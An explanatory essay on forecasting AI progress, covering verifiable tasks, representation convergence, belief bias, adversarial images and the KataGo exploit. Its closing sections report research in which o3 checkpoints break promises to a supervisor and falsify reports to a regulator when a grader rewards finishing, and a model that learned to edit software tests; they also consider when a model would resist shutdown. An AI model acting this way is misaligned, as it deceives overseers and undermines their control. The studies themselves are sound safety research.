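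The results now extend a little beyond mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Like the mathematics problems, these were theoretical, so they are only weak evidence of how well AI can do experimental work.

**Software** also came early, as both accounts predicted, but some software tasks remain hard even though their answers are easy to check. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Attempts are scored by training time, so they are easy to check. Volunteers had already cut that time from about 45 minutes to under two, so improving it further meant finding ideas they had missed. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 of labour on each further 1% gain. It let six AI models spend up to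 $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. The models did relatively well with small budgets but fell behind people as budgets grew.

Those were public models, and AI has since sped up research inside at least one company. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which supports Erdil's prediction that AI research would be among the first fields to change. Neither account predicted how large the effect would be, nor did many specialists. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

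**Open-ended science and law** support the account based on checking. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing experiments and weighing arguments are evolutionarily no older than mathematics, so age alone would predict that models do well at them too. Erdil could fairly reply that he listed only the abstract parts of research and warned that good data was scarce, but then the lack of data explains the result rather than the age of the skill.

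There is less evidence on law. In January, Narayanan called reasoning that could replace a lawyer's expertise "very much unsolved". The results on philosophical arguments fit his explanation, the lack of quick feedback, but they don't test legal work.

**Robotics** came later than mathematics and software, as Erdil predicted, but is now advancing quickly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Robots controlled by Claude Fable 5.2 have solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. On RoboDojo, the simulated two-armed robot, Fable also beat most AI systems built specifically for robots.

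A success rate of 96% still means one failure in every 25 attempts. A factory can plan for that many failures, but a surgeon can't. Sorting parts also involves repeating the same movements in a controlled place, while a plumber works in a different kitchen every day. Erdil's prediction about manual jobs has therefore held so far. Narayanan's warning that robotics might improve suddenly also looks right. The two are compatible because progress in a field can start late and then be rapid.

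### Evolutionary age or checkable answers

To test whether evolutionary age or checkable answers better explain how well AI does a task, a forecaster can compare tasks that differ in only one of these. Proving theorems and judging philosophical arguments are both evolutionarily recent skills, but only a proof has an answer that a computer can check. Because both skills are recent, evolutionary age can't explain why AI is far better at proving theorems, but checkable answers can.

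The opposite comparison is between an old skill and a recent one when both are easy to check. A program can score a simulated robot as readily as a piece of code, yet AI became good at code first. The age of the skills could explain this, but so could the data, since developers had vast amounts of published code and very little data on robot movements. Clocks are a better test because anyone can generate a million pictures of clock faces labeled with the correct times. Models still read clocks worse than people do, so the obstacle doesn't seem to be a lack of data or of correct answers. Reading a clock is a recent skill, but it relies on the ancient one of judging angles and positions by eye.

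Even here, the difference could come from effort, since developers have much more reason to train a model on software than on clocks, and clock scores have been rising quickly. Evolutionary age may therefore add something to a forecast, but the past two years give much stronger support for using checkable answers as a predictor. Neither fully explains the new robot skills. Some of these came without explicit training, so a forecaster who looked only at what a model could practise would have missed them.

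## Do systems built differently end up thinking and behaving like people?

Octopuses and people evolved camera-like eyes separately. Both have a lens that focuses an image onto a retina, because light behaves the same way for both. Someone who had studied only human eyes could have predicted the octopus's lens, but might also have wrongly predicted a blind spot. People have one because their nerve fibres leave the eye through the retina, whereas an octopus's fibres run behind it.

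If AI resembles people in this way, human thinking is still a useful guide to it despite the differences in hardware and training. A forecaster could expect AI to rely on similar ideas and get stuck in similar places. If AI merely gives similar answers, the guide may fail when conditions change. *Virtually Impossible*, by Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues, gives the example of a program that copies the movement of a nineteenth-century pocket watch's hands. A programmer could write it after watching the hands for a few hours, but it wouldn't show what happens to the real watch near a strong magnet or when nobody winds it.

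### How researchers compare two networks

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Researchers compare two networks by checking whether inputs with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the lists may differ in length and the same position can mean different things in different networks.

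Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, did this with 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture they found the ten others that the vision model placed nearest to it, and for each caption the ten nearest captions. Then they calculated

similarity = average of (neighbours that appear in both lists ÷ 10)

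If a picture of a lighthouse and its caption share two of their ten neighbours, that pair scores 0.2. Two unrelated models would average about 0.01 (10 ÷ 1,023).

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it tended to match the vision models. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models and found that the most capable ones resembled each other more than the weak ones did. They proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato, who thought an ideal reality lies behind what we see.

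They give several reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world where certain learners judge closeness by how often two events occur together:

closeness of a and b = log(chance of a when b is nearby ÷ chance of a overall)

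If every event produced exactly one picture and one sentence, any two pictures would occur together as often as the two matching sentences, so a model trained on pictures and a model trained on sentences would learn the same similarities. Colours come close to this one-to-one match. Huh and colleagues worked out how similar colours are from images alone and from language models alone, and both results roughly matched human colour perception. But most sentences leave out much of what a picture shows, and some sentences, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", can't be expressed in a picture.

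The highest similarity between a vision model and a language model was 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap reflected noise or real differences between the models.

### What later tests found

Similarity scores between models can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. Larger networks use longer lists of numbers to represent each input, which raises some similarity scores by chance. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 24-layer one gives 288 pairs that could match by chance, and comparing it with a 48-layer one gives 576.

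To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recalculated the similarity many times. They took a score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded as the new zero:

corrected score = (observed score − shuffled threshold) ÷ (1 − shuffled threshold)

The correction would shrink an observed score of 0.30 to 0.07 if the threshold were 0.25. Across 204 pairs of models, it lowered the correlation between similarity and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares the whole arrangement of inputs at once. On the measure of shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two measures differ in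 what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret.

The agreement on neighbours also depends on how many pictures the models can choose from. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the similarity between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million pictures. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle. In a huge one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the fall reflects a real difference between pictures and text. Agreement between pictures and text stayed stable when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection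 instead of the nearest ten items. Vision and language models therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Recent language models also didn't become more like vision models as their scores on reasoning tests rose.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree partly because some measures require more agreement than others. They also found that the correction for lucky matches can remove a trend that may be real. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best match, the correction did not reverse the trend. So it is still unclear whether the whole arrangement converges.

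Even a high similarity score may have little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights scored 0.864 on one common measure, while trained models scored 0.612. The untrained models had learned nothing, so their similarity must have come from their shared design or from the measure itself. The trained models were most alike in how they processed their input, and they were more alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on related philosophical grounds that a correlation between representations doesn't establish that they represent the same reality.

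The shared categories suggest that AI will sort the world into roughly the kinds of things that people recognise, such as clocks and cars. They are little help in forecasting how well AI will do tasks that depend on fine detail, such as reading a clock or judging whether a car will fit a gap.

### Comparisons with brain recordings

Those studies compare machines with other machines. To compare a language model with a brain, researchers record people's brain activity while they listen to a story, give the model the same words, and look for weights that turn the model's internal numbers into the recorded activity:

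predicted activity = w₁ × number₁ + w₂ × number₂ + … 

They then test the formula on a part of the story they didn't use to find the weights. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that for some recordings, the best language models predicted nearly all the activity that any model could, given the noise in the data.

Being able to predict brain activity from a language model's internal numbers is weaker evidence of similar thinking than it sounds. The model supplies thousands of numbers, and the formula can use any that happen to help. In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined recordings from earlier studies, which had often tested their formulas on moments right next to the ones used to find the weights. With the data split that way, a simple feature that recorded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than a language model did. Gröger and colleagues cite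 research showing that the choice of similarity measure can change which model looks most like a brain.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a way to test the Platonic hypothesis on brains. If models approach an ideal representation as they grow, and brains share that representation, then larger models should match brains better. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) provides a small test, using brain recordings from 112 people who listened to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. In three families of language models, going from about 7 billion parameters to 13 or 14 billion didn't consistently improve predictions of brain activity. This doesn't support the hypothesis, but it doesn't refute it either, because doubling a model's size is a modest change.

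The evidence is better for the early stages of vision. Networks that learn from photographs develop first-layer detectors for edges at particular angles, and animals' brains develop similar detectors. Engineers don't design the networks' detectors, and the networks don't need any human text to learn them.

### Human-like mistakes in logic

People often accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion, a mistake psychologists call belief bias. One such argument is "All things with an engine need oil. Cars need oil. Therefore, cars have engines." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because something can need oil without having an engine.

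Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models make the same mistake. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), they found it in arguments like the one about cars and in a classic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. People do much better on the puzzle when the rule is familiar, such as a minimum drinking age, than when it concerns arbitrary letters and numbers. Later researchers found similar effects in other kinds of logic. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a possible explanation from a study of the parts of a network that carry out the reasoning. The models had learned general rules of logic, but these were mixed up with their knowledge of the world.

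Models' bias toward believable conclusions may disappear as they improve. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. On average, accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher when logic and belief pointed to the same answer than when they conflicted. In the four most accurate models, the difference was under two points.

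The average is doubtful, however, because of the mix of arguments in the test. The totals that Poddar and colleagues give imply this breakdown:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable or meaningless conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid argument | 20 | 64 |

Logic and belief agree in 82 arguments (18 valid, 64 invalid) and conflict in 78 (58 valid, 20 invalid). A model that rejected every argument would be right on 64 of the 82 (78%) and 20 of the 78 (26%). It would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points even if beliefs had no effect on its answers. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest measured bias, 46.9 points, but accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, so its score may mostly reflect a tendency to answer "incorrect".

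The result for the best models is more reliable, because they made almost no mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 99.6% of the arguments correctly. Human errors were thus a reasonable guide to the mistakes of earlier language models, but on simple arguments like these they no longer predict much about the best models.

### Images that fool networks but not people

Some of the clearest evidence against convergence comes from pictures that researchers alter on purpose. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google took a photograph that a network had labelled a panda with 57.7% confidence. They added a pattern too faint for people to notice, and the network labelled the new picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

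The method reverses training. An attacker leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts the picture to increase the error:

new pixel value = old value + tiny step × direction that increases the error

A typical picture for such a network contains about 150,000 pixel values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect.

The same altered picture often fools other networks, including some with a different design. These networks have converged on features that people don't use. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that such features can carry real information. They altered pictures so that a network mistook each one for a randomly chosen kind of object, then labelled the pictures with those mistakes. The labels looked like nonsense to a person, yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified 63% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.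 It had learned from faint patterns that distinguish one kind of object from another. A machine that learns from the same world as a person therefore won't necessarily notice the same things.

The main defence, including altered pictures in training, has helped only partly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, the best networks classify nearly all ordinary pictures correctly. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record on altered pictures to 74%, about three points above the previous best. They estimated that people would get only about 90%, because the alterations sometimes change what a small picture shows. People can make some of the same mistakes as networks when they see an altered picture for less than a tenth of a second, so the gap between people and networks is smaller than it first seemed.

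### The strategy that beats superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, and plays far better than any person. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to find KataGo's weaknesses. That program eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it was so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it.

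The researchers' program gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't react until it is too late to save its stones, though a competent amateur would see the danger. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

The researchers tested three defences in 2024. Each gave some protection against the attacks they already knew, but they could train a new attacker to beat every one:

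| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Train KataGo on positions from the attack | 91% |
| Alternate between training new attackers and retraining KataGo | 81% |
| Use a different type of network | 78% |

The weakness is surprising because similar programs learn human concepts. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind and Google, working with the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, found that they could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal numbers, although it had never seen a human game. A program can evidently share many human concepts and still fail in ways that no good human player would.

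People have blind spots too, but theirs are harder to exploit. An attacker can play millions of games against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo, which learns nothing from losing, while a person would become suspicious after a few defeats. Forecasters have to account for this difference when predicting how AI will cope with determined opponents, though they can largely ignore it when predicting average performance.

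### Three causes of likeness

AI could resemble people because both deal with the same world, because it learned from human writing, or because both have limited time and memory. The cause affects whether the resemblance will last as developers rely less on imitation and more on reinforcement learning.

| Cause | Possible example | Expected effect of more reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The same world | Edge detectors, chess concepts | Likeness lasts where tasks depend on the same facts |
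| Human writing | Tone, opinions, common misconceptions | Likeness fades unless developers reward it |
| Limited time and memory | Shortcuts and rules of thumb | Likeness lasts until models have computation to spare |

AlphaZero's chess concepts are good evidence for the first cause, because human games can't explain them. There is also evidence for the second cause, since Binz and colleagues found that the training after imitation makes models worse at predicting human behaviour.

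The third cause is harder to isolate. The best models may show almost no belief bias because they had enough computation to check the logic instead of relying on prior knowledge, or because developers had rewarded correct reasoning. Researchers could separate these explanations by varying how long one model reasons, without retraining it. Poddar and colleagues came close to this when they told models to think step by step. That made no clear difference to accuracy, but they didn't control how long the models reasoned.

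Huh and colleagues note that the likeness may also arise because developers often try to build systems that think like people. They limit their hypothesis to systems that do many tasks well. A model trained on one narrow task may find a shortcut without learning much about the rest of the world. More reinforcement learning could therefore make models less like people if the tasks are narrow, but preserve some of the likeness if the tasks are varied.

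### Predicting what AI will try to do

Even if AI resembles people in perception or logic, it may not share their motives. Karpathy predicted in 2025 that training models on task rewards would give them an urge to work out what a task rewards. Someone reasoning from human motives might instead expect a model to please its users, obey its employer or protect itself.

These possibilities are hard to tell apart, because a model that does what its developers intend and a model that only seeks high scores behave identically whenever the scores reward what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. Their experiment had three steps:

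1. They generated thousands of false documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader (the program that scores a model's work in training) rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty. In the other set, the two preferences were reversed.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a programming job and made them promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. The copies could finish the job only by breaking the promise.

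| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference also grew in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. Before these honesty tests, Højmark and colleagues had run the experiment on harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. When the conflict was between two of those other three, its choices changed much less. If the later versions had simply been better at remembering documents or following instructions, those choices should also have shifted.

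*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, gives an example of the behaviour. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

These results fit Karpathy's prediction well, but they come from a single training run, and the versions tested had received no safety training, so they don't establish how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave. Other models provide some support. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained one of OpenAI's open models with rewards for passing software tests, and the model had learned to cheat by editing the tests. Its average tendency to follow the grader on one point of programming style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The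 same kind of training raised the score of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, only from 2 points to 15.

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. Telling it that the grader rewarded finishing therefore didn't make it more dishonest, but telling it that the grader rewarded honesty made it far more honest. The experiment doesn't show why the model follows the grader. It might treat a high score as a goal in itself, or seek one to keep developers from changing some other goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking.

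The result doesn't rule out human comparisons either, since students who learn what an examiner gives marks for often change how they write, regardless of what their teacher prefers. But a forecaster could as easily have compared the model to a loyal employee and predicted the opposite. Karpathy's account gave a clearer prediction in advance, because it implies that more training on rewards should make models pay more attention to whatever is rewarded.

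A forecaster who knows only what a system is rewarded for can't always predict what it will learn. In an earlier experiment that Højmark and colleagues describe, developers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, since both habits earned the same reward in training.

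The two approaches also lead to different predictions about shutdown. A model that had picked up a human fear of death from its training text should resist being switched off whether or not it had work to do, while one that had learned only to collect task rewards should resist mainly when shutdown would leave a task unfinished. Researchers could test this by trying to shut down the same model before and after it finishes its work.
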